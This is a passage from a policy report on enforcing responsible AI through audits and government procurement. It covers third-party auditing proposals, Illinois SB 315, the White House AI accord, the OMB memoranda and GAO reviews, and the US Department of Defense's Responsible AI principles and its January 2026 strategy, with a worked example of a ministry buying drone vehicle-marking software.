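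Under this proposal, each finding would come with the assumptions it depends on and would lapse when they stopped being true. This is a sensible response to constant updates. If the ministry's supplier retrained its model in March, a favourable finding from February would expire without anyone having to notice that it was out of date.

Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart as evidence that outside scrutiny helps. These tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Because both institutes are government bodies, the example supports independent testing more than it supports the market of private auditors that the paper recommends. Several contributors also work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from such a market.

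### New demands for audits

The British government has concentrated on the supply of auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the country's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Third-party firms were only a small part of the market, and the roadmap aimed to help them grow.

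Two initiatives have followed. Crick notes that the National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement is part of a government AI Assurance Innovation Fund. In June 2026, the government launched a consortium of interested organisations with BCS, the professional body for IT (*UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, Computer Weekly, 2026). Better methods and more auditors should help any company that wants an audit, but neither initiative requires a company to have one.

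Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, resembles the California and New York laws but adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind.

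According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor must examine whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The last may be the most important, because an auditor could treat a vague framework as a gap in itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the duty with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires and calls it a significant change from self-reported compliance.

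The other new commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), is voluntary. The heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

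The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so some auditors may start with few standards to audit against. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

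| | Gujarat's new rules | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor checks | Pollution levels that another team can measure again | The developer's compliance with its own framework, its controls and any material gaps | Whether the developer's controls work as intended |
| Possible penalties | Fines, closure or loss of electricity | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None in law |

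Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports the fines. In both American schemes, the developer hires its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules, but Illinois adds a penalty and a public summary of each audit.

### Credit without scrutiny

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop checking for themselves. Suppose the ministry skips its own test on 628 vehicles because an independent firm has audited its supplier. If the firm looked only at the supplier's paperwork, its audit doesn't replace the evidence the test would have provided. Published audits can also give too favourable a picture if companies keep other audits private, as some employers in New York did.

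Desai similarly criticises the White House accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave out the most serious risks, and customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the accord's wording supports her criticism. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the test is whether controls are "operating as intended", so a filter designed to block half of all dangerous requests would pass if it did so.

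Defenders of audits reply that these faults come from bad design, and that without audits the public would have to rely on companies checking their own work. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before taking jobs with the companies they audit, and answer to a supervisory body that could revoke their accreditation. Standard reports would state what the auditors examined and how much they took on trust. The Gujarat trial supports the claim about design, since the same audit firms reported much more honestly when their incentives changed.

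But governments have rarely changed those incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States set up a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but did not require companies to rotate auditors, a measure three former heads of the financial regulator had supported. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors. AI companies are unlikely to adopt such a reform voluntarily.

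A large customer can require an independent audit without waiting for a new law. The ministry could choose the auditor, pay it a fixed fee from its own budget and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of purchase, with particularly strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. The supplier would still control access to its model and records, so the ministry would have to secure that access before signing the contract, while it could still buy from someone else.

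## Procurement as a means of enforcement

A company may face no penalty for breaking its own ethical principles, but it can lose a sale if it fails a test written into a contract. The buyer sets its conditions before paying and, once the contract is signed, can withhold payment, cancel or go to court if the company doesn't meet them.

A buyer's task is also simpler than a regulator's. New York City has to find out which employers use hiring software before it can fine them, whereas the defence ministry knows what it is buying and can test it first. Contracts can cover products that the law does not, such as the military systems that the EU's AI Act excludes.

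Procurement enforces a principle only while the buyer cares about it, because a contract mainly protects the parties to it. If software bought by a ministry marks a farmer's truck as military, the farmer usually can't sue the supplier for breaking its promise to the ministry, and the ministry can waive that promise whenever it likes.

### The six phases of a purchase

Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), want states to apply their own principles for military AI during procurement, because buyers and suppliers settle much of a system's design then, including how operators will oversee it and who will maintain it. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. Their advice is most specific about the requirements and the contract, and the table extends it to the other phases.

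| Phase | What responsible AI asks | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the need | Does this task need AI, and could the military use it lawfully? | Compare the software with hiring more analysts |
| Specify the requirements | Can testers check each requirement, and can a contract contain it? | Fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles wrongly marked, in summer daylight |
| Explore suppliers and invite bids | Do suppliers know what they will have to prove? | Tell bidders about the test on 628 vehicles and the access it needs |
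| Evaluate, negotiate and select | Are the suppliers' claims true? | Run every bidder's software on the same unseen footage |
| Manage the contract and delivery | Who must deliver, prove and answer for what? | Test on delivery and after every update |
| Review | Did the purchase do what the buyer wanted? | Measure how many wrong marks the analysts catch, and record the lessons |

Goussac and Boulanin make three general demands of buyers: that they question whether they need the AI, keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision.

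Asking whether it needs the software could change the ministry's plans. Its drones film about 10,200 vehicles a month. At one minute per vehicle, checking them all by hand would take 170 hours, or roughly one analyst's working month. If that is the whole job, the ministry might do better to hire an analyst. The software would be easier to justify if analysts spent most of their time searching empty roads for vehicles, or if commanders needed answers within seconds.

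The ministry could employ its own experts to do independent testing or use outside evaluators it trusts. Independent expertise matters more as militaries work out their requirements with suppliers, which many now want to do. Collaboration can help a buyer understand what it needs, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that industry may shape the requirements. A ministry without technical staff might not notice that a supplier had proposed a requirement to suit its own product.

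When software arrives in stages, it is easy to end up with no one responsible for the whole. Suppose a ministry accepts a basic version in March and then 12 monthly updates. Twelve officials might each approve a small change without anyone approving the software as it stands a year later.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already imposes a legal duty during procurement. When states bound by the protocol study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, they must check whether it would break international law. But the protocol doesn't define "new" or "weapon", so it is unclear whether software that only marks vehicles needs a review, or whether each update needs one.

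Goussac and Boulanin relied on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments in faster purchasing processes. They therefore argue about what procurement could achieve, without measuring its results so far.

### Terms for the ministry's contract

In plain words, the ministry's contract could contain the following terms. The time limits are only illustrations.

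1. In summer daylight, with the listed camera, flying heights and terrain, the software wrongly marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as military. The ministry will test it on 628 civilian vehicles and reject it if it makes more than two errors.
2. The software also finds an agreed minimum share of military vehicles.
3. The ministry, or a tester it chooses, may test any version at any time on footage the supplier has not seen. The supplier will provide the access and help this requires.
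4. The supplier will give 30 days' notice of every update, including changes to any model it buys from another company. The ministry will keep using the old version until the new one passes the tests.
5. The software will log every mark, with the image, the time, the software version and the analyst's decision. The ministry owns the logs.
6. The supplier will report any fault that could cause wrong marks within 72 hours of learning about it, even if another customer found it.
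7. The ministry may suspend the software immediately if it suspects a breach of these terms, and it pays nothing during a justified suspension. If the supplier can't fix the problem within 60 days, the ministry may leave without penalty.
8. When the contract ends, the supplier will hand over the logs and labelled footage in a format that other companies can use. It will keep the last approved version running for six months.
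9. Each side will name a person who answers for carrying out these terms.

Without the second term, software that marked nothing would pass. The fourth term needs an exception for urgent security fixes, perhaps with a shorter test. None of the terms makes the supplier responsible for an inattentive analyst, so the ministry must manage that risk itself. Suppliers will also charge more to accept these duties, or decline to bid.

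*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, has precedents for several contract terms. It requires US civilian agencies to use their own data for independent tests. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to test, and contracts must protect agencies from being locked in to one vendor.

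OMB is less strict about updates. It only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. It also says agencies should "consider" asking for notice of new AI features. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum, test a product carefully at purchase, and still end up using a later version that nobody in government has tested.

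### The US rules for civilian agencies

OMB issued two companion memoranda on the same day in April 2025. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, and M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how they use it. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Software can be high-impact even if a person checks its output. OMB lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country and screening applicants for federal jobs.

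An agency must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI:

- test it before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use;
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it and the signature of the person who accepts the risk;
- monitor it for poor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
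- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI. M-25-22 extends the requirements to purchased AI by requiring contracts to ensure compliance.

Agencies can avoid some or all of the practices in three ways. An official can determine in writing that a use in one of the 15 categories isn't high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption could matter a lot, because most of the AI uses in the government's 2025 inventory were still in pilots or earlier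 stages, according to FedScoop, a news site about federal technology.

Both memoranda exclude national security systems, so they would probably not cover the drone software if the ministry were American. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, which leaves enforcement largely to the agencies and OMB.

### How agencies complied in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices or stop using their high-impact AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies, suggests that the deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the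 requirements.

Other agencies did worse. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had posted no update. They had a year's notice, and the Biden administration had introduced similar practices in 2024.

Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, including two Microsoft Copilot tools at the Department of Energy and a records system at the Environmental Protection Agency. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system removes all seven duties, and the agency that reclassifies it is the one that would otherwise have to carry them out.

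*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial rebuild of the government's 2025 data, counts 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then ruled were not. Waivers were much rarer. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies to use one, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies have to recertify waivers every year and report each one to OMB within 30 days, which may make reclassification more attractive than a waiver.

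Agencies also differ in the share of their AI uses they consider high-impact. According to FedScoop, the share in 2025 was 59% at the VA, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security, but less than 1% at Health and Human Services. Some of this variation reflects the agencies' work, since the VA, for example, runs hospitals. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since called for better classification.

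Whether hiring software counts as high-impact depends on how "a principal basis" is interpreted. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) describes advice from the government's personnel office that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact. But if software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has effectively rejected the other 480, even though the recruiter chooses whom to hire.

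Homeland Security posted its update months after the deadline, and a policy lawyer told FedScoop that the revisions were "puzzling and uneven". The department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

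### Canada's graded assessment

Canada sorts automated decision systems into four impact levels, whereas the United States has a single threshold. Before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's risks and the measures against them. The department publishes the result. The score determines the system's level, and higher levels carry stricter duties. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

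A graded system gives departments less reason to dispute how their software is classified. A Canadian department that lowers its score by one level escapes only some duties, whereas an American agency that reclassifies its software escapes them all. But the Canadian department still fills in the questionnaire itself, and its answers can't replace a test. They could show that the ministry's software is dangerous, but not whether the software wrongly marks 0.5% or 5% of civilian vehicles.

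Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government*, wants the United States to adopt impact assessments too. He praises Canada for requiring departments to explain risks and benefits and consult certain stakeholders from the start. He would also make agencies take public comment and respond to it before they use AI for sensitive purposes.

### Thirteen American purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The buyers were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Officials at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce reported the same six areas of difficulty.

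| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding technical experts | VA officials buying software for benefits claims struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor |
| Securing rights to data and intellectual property | The disaster agency FEMA could not share its software's damage assessments with state and federal partners |
| Slow procedures | VA leaders said a standard contract could take two years to award |
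| Writing requirements and contract terms | Early contracts for Project Maven lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account |
| Testing before and after purchase | Officials at NIST said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist |
| Predicting costs | The Army rejected a proposed licence fee of about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year |

One of the health purchases was software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The VA dropped it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. That was a sensible use of a review, but officials did not record what they learned, even though the department has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

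FEMA similarly bought software that assessed damaged buildings from aerial images. Officials found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions that looked different from those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of doing so. FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months, and staff elsewhere could have used the same contract without knowing about the problem. FEMA has since retired the software.

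Homeland Security bought a facial matching licence for the whole department, including airport security. A broad licence saves money, but evidence from one use may not apply to another. A test on passengers who stand still in front of a camera would be poor evidence of how well the software matches photographs taken in the street.

None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. Officials said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common each problem is across the government.

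### What weakens the buyer

A right to test is of little use to an agency without staff to do the testing. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists limited staff capacity among the main obstacles to using AI, and shortages also affect the controls an agency promises to apply. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture says the department no longer has the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He wants to rely on limited permissions and continuous monitoring instead. Those can limit the damage an AI agent does to a network, but the ministry couldn't use them to determine whether a truck was civilian.

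A buyer's threat to leave also depends on having another supplier. If only one company's software can handle the ministry's footage, that company can refuse the contract terms or raise its price at renewal. It may even limit how the ministry uses the product. Buying as a group can help, and GSA now negotiates AI agreements for the whole US government. But if every agency then adopts the same few products, switching suppliers becomes harder for all of them.

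Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a buyer enforces its contracts. The US Department of Defense doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, and GAO had to choose its military cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities. The department also buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. These agreements can attract companies that don't normally work for the government, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

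Most of the contracts that GAO examined were for services, which vendors often keep updating. Frequent updates make testing expensive. If the supplier updates the ministry's software every month and each test needs new footage, the ministry has to film 7,536 civilian vehicles a year. More tests also give good software more chances to fail. A version with a true error rate of 0.1% passes the 628-vehicle test 97.4% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 12 such versions fails in a year is about 27% (1 − 0.974^12). The ministry could reduce both problems by accepting updates twice a year, with a faster route for security fixes.

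Some AI reaches agencies without going through a proper purchase. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot the agency had not requested. Nobody had specified what the chatbot should do, so the agency had no requirement to test it against. M-25-22 also exempts AI embedded in common commercial products, such as the spelling suggestions in a word processor. The exemption is reasonable for spelling, but vendors can later add more powerful features to the same product.

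Free and very cheap offers create a similar problem. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered US agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. At that price, officials have little financial reason to ask whether they need the product, and by the time the price rises, their staff may depend on it. An agency could avoid this by treating the activation of any significant AI feature as a purchase, whatever it costs.

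### The case for speed

Careful procurement can be so slow that it causes harm. If a defence ministry spends two years choosing software that would protect its soldiers, some of them may die in the meantime. The US Air Force's F-35 programme began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011, whereas two defence technology companies told a British parliamentary committee that AI products develop in weeks or months. In Ukraine, where an enemy's countermeasures can cancel out a new system's advantage within months, military units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products.

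Goussac and Boulanin reply that clear requirements can save time. Suppliers that know the acceptable error rate and the test in advance can design for them, which avoids repeated requests for documents and expensive changes later. They therefore want states to publish their expectations. Nobody has measured how much time this would save, but GAO's cases suggest that leaving requirements out can give agencies less control over vendors. The US Department of Defense initially funded Project Maven without well-defined requirements in order to move quickly. Officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and had to add performance requirements to later contracts. FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline for software that helps communities plan for disasters, so it could not require the vendor to test the software after the award.

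Testing also seems to cause little of the delay. VA leaders blamed the two-year wait for a contract on market research and an approval process that can take up to a year. A buyer can shorten those steps and still test. Maven's managers later gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. The ministry could likewise give small contracts to three suppliers and test their products on one set of footage.

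## Responsible AI in the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and has since been trying to turn them into procedures. It has published documents at almost every step, so outsiders can trace how a principle in a memorandum led to a test. In January 2026, its leadership changed what the department means by "Responsible AI".

### Five principles, six tenets and 64 tasks

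The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, the first military in the world to do so, according to its *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a website of questions and tools for AI projects. The deputy secretary restated the principles in a memorandum the next year (Department of Defense, 2021).

| Principle | What the department commits itself to | What it leaves open for software that marks vehicles |
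|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Who answers for a wrong mark that an analyst approved |
| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Whether extra errors on one region's farm trucks count as bias |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation | How much the supplier must reveal about its training data |
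| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance for those uses throughout its life | What error rate is acceptable |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch them off | How the software would recognise that it is making mistakes |

The Department of Defense's five AI principles are better than many corporate principles. The "reliable" principle requires someone to define a system's use and test the system for that use, which rules out buying a product based only on a demonstration. But none of the five sets a limit that a system could fail to meet.

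The 2021 memorandum added six "foundational tenets", which are mostly instructions to the bureaucracy:

- **Governance:** set up oversight and make clear who is accountable.
- **Warfighter trust:** train users, and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and measures of an algorithm's confidence.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** apply risk management from design through purchase to use.
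- **Requirements validation:** write Responsible AI into the requirements for AI systems.
- **Ecosystem:** work with allies, universities and industry.
- **Workforce:** recruit and train people who can do all this.

For a buyer, requirements validation matters most, because testers can't reject a product for breaking a principle that never reached its written requirements.

The memorandum gave a new Responsible AI Working Council 150 days, until October 2021, to write a final plan. The plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, came out in June 2022. It divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that the five principles were not enough to put responsible AI into practice, and it considered common definitions one of the department's first needs.

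### Worksheets for suppliers

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, had started earlier. It wrote worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system, with questions about possible harms, performance measures and plans for handling errors. Eleven suppliers tried them in 2022, and the DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes the trial with unusual candor.

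Many suppliers first sent answers too short to judge. DIU concluded that it should tell them in advance how much work it expected, roughly two to six hours per worksheet. One supplier didn't want to explain how it checked for bias, because the explanation might reveal its algorithm. DIU resolved this by promising confidentiality and asking for the measures the company used, without the source code.

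DIU also told suppliers that success meant disclosing and documenting problems, even unsolved ones. A supplier could therefore report that its software fails in snow and still complete the process, but someone else would have to decide whether the failure ruled out the purchase. A contract could require a company to complete the worksheets to DIU's satisfaction, though no statute did.

Suppliers that understood responsible AI well also tended to perform better overall, so DIU suggested considering this understanding when choosing between bids. The evidence is weak, with only 11 suppliers and no published figures, and capable companies may be better at both responsible AI and the rest of their work.

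The biggest weakness was monitoring after delivery. The department often had neither the people nor the tools to monitor a supplier's product, so it relied on suppliers to monitor themselves, and its customers rarely budgeted for this work. DIU knew of no AI audit of a deployed system in the department.

### From "governable" to a test

The Toolkit incorporates DIU's worksheets and NIST's risk framework, according to the Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*. It guides a team from identifying concerns to monitoring the finished system, and marks certain items as "gates" that the team should settle before starting the next stage. The site describes how a project might apply the principle "governable" to object-detection software.

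| Document | What it adds to "governable" |
|---|---|
| Principles (2020) | Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences |
| Tenets (2021) | Testing should include real-time monitoring and measures of an algorithm's confidence |
| Pathway (2022) | Named offices should build the tools for this |
| Toolkit | Projects can use techniques that estimate whether a system is competent to judge a particular case |
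| A project's own gate | The system must reach a threshold that the project chooses |

One such technique, out-of-distribution detection, compares each new image with the software's training images and flags it if it differs too much. If the defence ministry's vehicle software had been trained on summer footage, it could leave vehicles in snow for the analyst to classify.

To turn this into a requirement, suppose again that the software wrongly marks 8% of the civilian vehicles it classifies in snow, and that 10,000 civilian vehicles pass in a snowy month. If it declines to classify a share d of them, the number of wrong marks is:

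10,000 × (1 − d) × 8%

The ministry's limit is 1% of civilian vehicles, or 100, so d has to be more than 87.5%. Testers could check this with 23 snowy images. If the software declines all 23, the ministry can be 95% confident that d is above 87.5%, since 0.875^23 is just under 5%. The images must come from different days and places.

The department's documents supply only part of this concrete check. The 87.5% figure comes from the ministry's own error limit, and the Toolkit leaves such thresholds to each project. The ministry would also need to limit how often the software declines to classify vehicles in summer, or a program that never classified anything would pass. The protection would also require labour, since checking 8,750 vehicles by hand at one minute each takes about 146 hours.

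The detector would also miss errors caused by mislabeled training data, because a farmer's pickup in July would closely resemble that data. The Toolkit acknowledges that competence estimates address only part of the principle. People's ability to switch a system off needs a separate test, in which someone orders the software off during an exercise and measures how long it takes.

The Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own.

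### Directive 3000.09

The department's strictest requirements apply to weapons. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, was first issued in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the revision as the first major update. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must go through rigorous hardware and software verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, first before formal development and again before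 fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

The directive also gives the ethical principles some force. According to the Toolkit, the 2023 version requires projects to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the principles and the pathway. A team can use the voluntary Toolkit to prepare that evidence, and the officials who read it can refuse to approve the weapon.

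Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision had made a vague process usable by adding a flowchart and a working group to manage reviews, but had set no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the secrecy of the reviews. When it asked whether any weapon had gone through the process in the previous decade, an official replied that he could not comment on individual systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

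The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. If the ministry were American, the directive probably wouldn't cover its vehicle software, because an analyst checks the marks and a commander decides what to attack. It would cover the same software if engineers connected it to a missile that fired at marked vehicles. That distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that people actually check the marks. If analysts accept almost every mark, the software may influence who dies nearly as much as an autonomous weapon would, without the senior review. People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, which is why Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the definitions need an update.

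### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, sent its senior officials and commanders a six-page memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the current administration's name for the department). The memorandum orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

The passage on Responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", contains two conditions. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models free from supplier policies that may limit lawful military uses. Hegseth also ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days, which has brought it into conflict with a supplier.

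The 2020 principles were promises about how the department would build and use AI. The new passage is mainly about what sort of model companies may sell to the department, and neither condition concerns testing, human judgement or the ability to switch a system off.

Hegseth gave the department's AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made objectivity a primary criterion for purchases. He did not define the term beyond the rule against ideological tuning. For a chatbot that summarises intelligence, a benchmark might check whether the model gives accurate answers on politically sensitive subjects. Such a benchmark would be useful, but only for questions with answers that people of different politics accept as true. Objectivity in this sense hardly matters for software that marks vehicles, because the department needs to know how often the software is wrong.

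The memorandum could also cause some friction with the principle "equitable". Suppose developers add footage of farm trucks from a region where the software makes too many mistakes. This reduces bias and makes the software more accurate, so the memorandum does not forbid it, but a cautious official might still avoid anything with "bias" in its description.

Speed is a second primary criterion for purchases. The AI office must arrange with suppliers for the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. The ministry could probably run a laboratory test in 30 days if it already had the footage and the testers. It would struggle to organise an operational test with real analysts, and it would have to start again with the next model. The order requires only that the department be able to deploy within 30 days, so the department can still hold back a model that fails a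 test. But the leaders of the seven flagship projects report every month on how fast they deploy, and a leader who waits for more evidence will look slow. The AI office must also measure how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but the memorandum lists no measure of errors or harm to civilians.

Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification, along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. The law requires some operational testing of major weapons programmes, so the board can't waive it. But Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI guidance are the department's own policies, so the board appears able to waive their requirements. The memorandum sets no standard for granting a waiver and does not require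 the board to publish its decisions.

### What remains in force

The memorandum does not repeal any of the earlier documents by name, but it requires the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. A document that has not been changed may therefore have less authority than it did before.

GAO's 14 October 2026 review of responsible AI use in the department still defines Responsible AI as the approach that implements the 2020 principles, and it treats the pathway's division of responsibilities as current. Directive 3000.09 also appears to remain in force, since Tan was still arguing in July for changes to its definitions. The worksheets and the Toolkit did not need to be repealed because they were never binding on the whole department.

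An official buying AI in late 2026 therefore has to apply both the principle "reliable", which calls for testing throughout a system's life, and a newer strategy, signed by the head of the department, that lists testing as an obstacle. Officials can cite the principle to justify testing or the strategy to justify moving quickly.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Commercial models improve so quickly that a force with last year's model may be at a disadvantage. A new model may also make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, in which case slow approval keeps the worse model in use. He also wants operators to try systems in the field and report back within days, which could reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss.

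All of this is plausible, but it doesn't justify ranking one risk above the other in every case. Suppose a test delays some software by t weeks, and the software would save s lives a week. Suppose also that there is a probability p of a serious fault that the test would catch, and that the fault would otherwise cost h lives before anyone noticed. If lives are the only consideration, the test is worth the delay when:

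p × h > s × t

If software would save one life a week, delaying it for a two-week test would lose two lives. If a fault would kill 50 people, the test is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is 10% (an expected five deaths) but not when it is 1% (half a death). These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, but whether a test justifies the delay clearly depends on the system. A tool that drafts supply orders should not be treated the same as one that proposes targets. The calculation also gives equal weight to the lives of soldiers and foreign civilians, and leaves out who consented to the risk.

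Critics fear that oversight will become the exception. Officials ordinarily need permission to skip a test, but once the department treats tests as potential blockers, with a board that meets every month to remove them, officials have to justify testing instead. The memorandum creates no similar board to which testers could appeal. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) adds that the department may be deploying AI before it has the capacity to evaluate it.

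The department used to deny that Responsible AI conflicted much with fast adoption. Its 2022 pathway presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because soldiers who trust a system will use it. Project Maven's first deployment supports this, since the troops who received the software disconnected it. The board could also help if it mainly removes duplicate paperwork, such as a second security approval for a product another office has already cleared. Its effect will depend on which requirements it waives and for which systems.

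### The October 2026 GAO review

GAO examined whether the department was carrying out its own Responsible AI guidance. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has overall responsibility, and that officer's office (the CDAO) writes guidance and policy. The armed services and defence agencies must apply both to their own systems and find the staff to do so.

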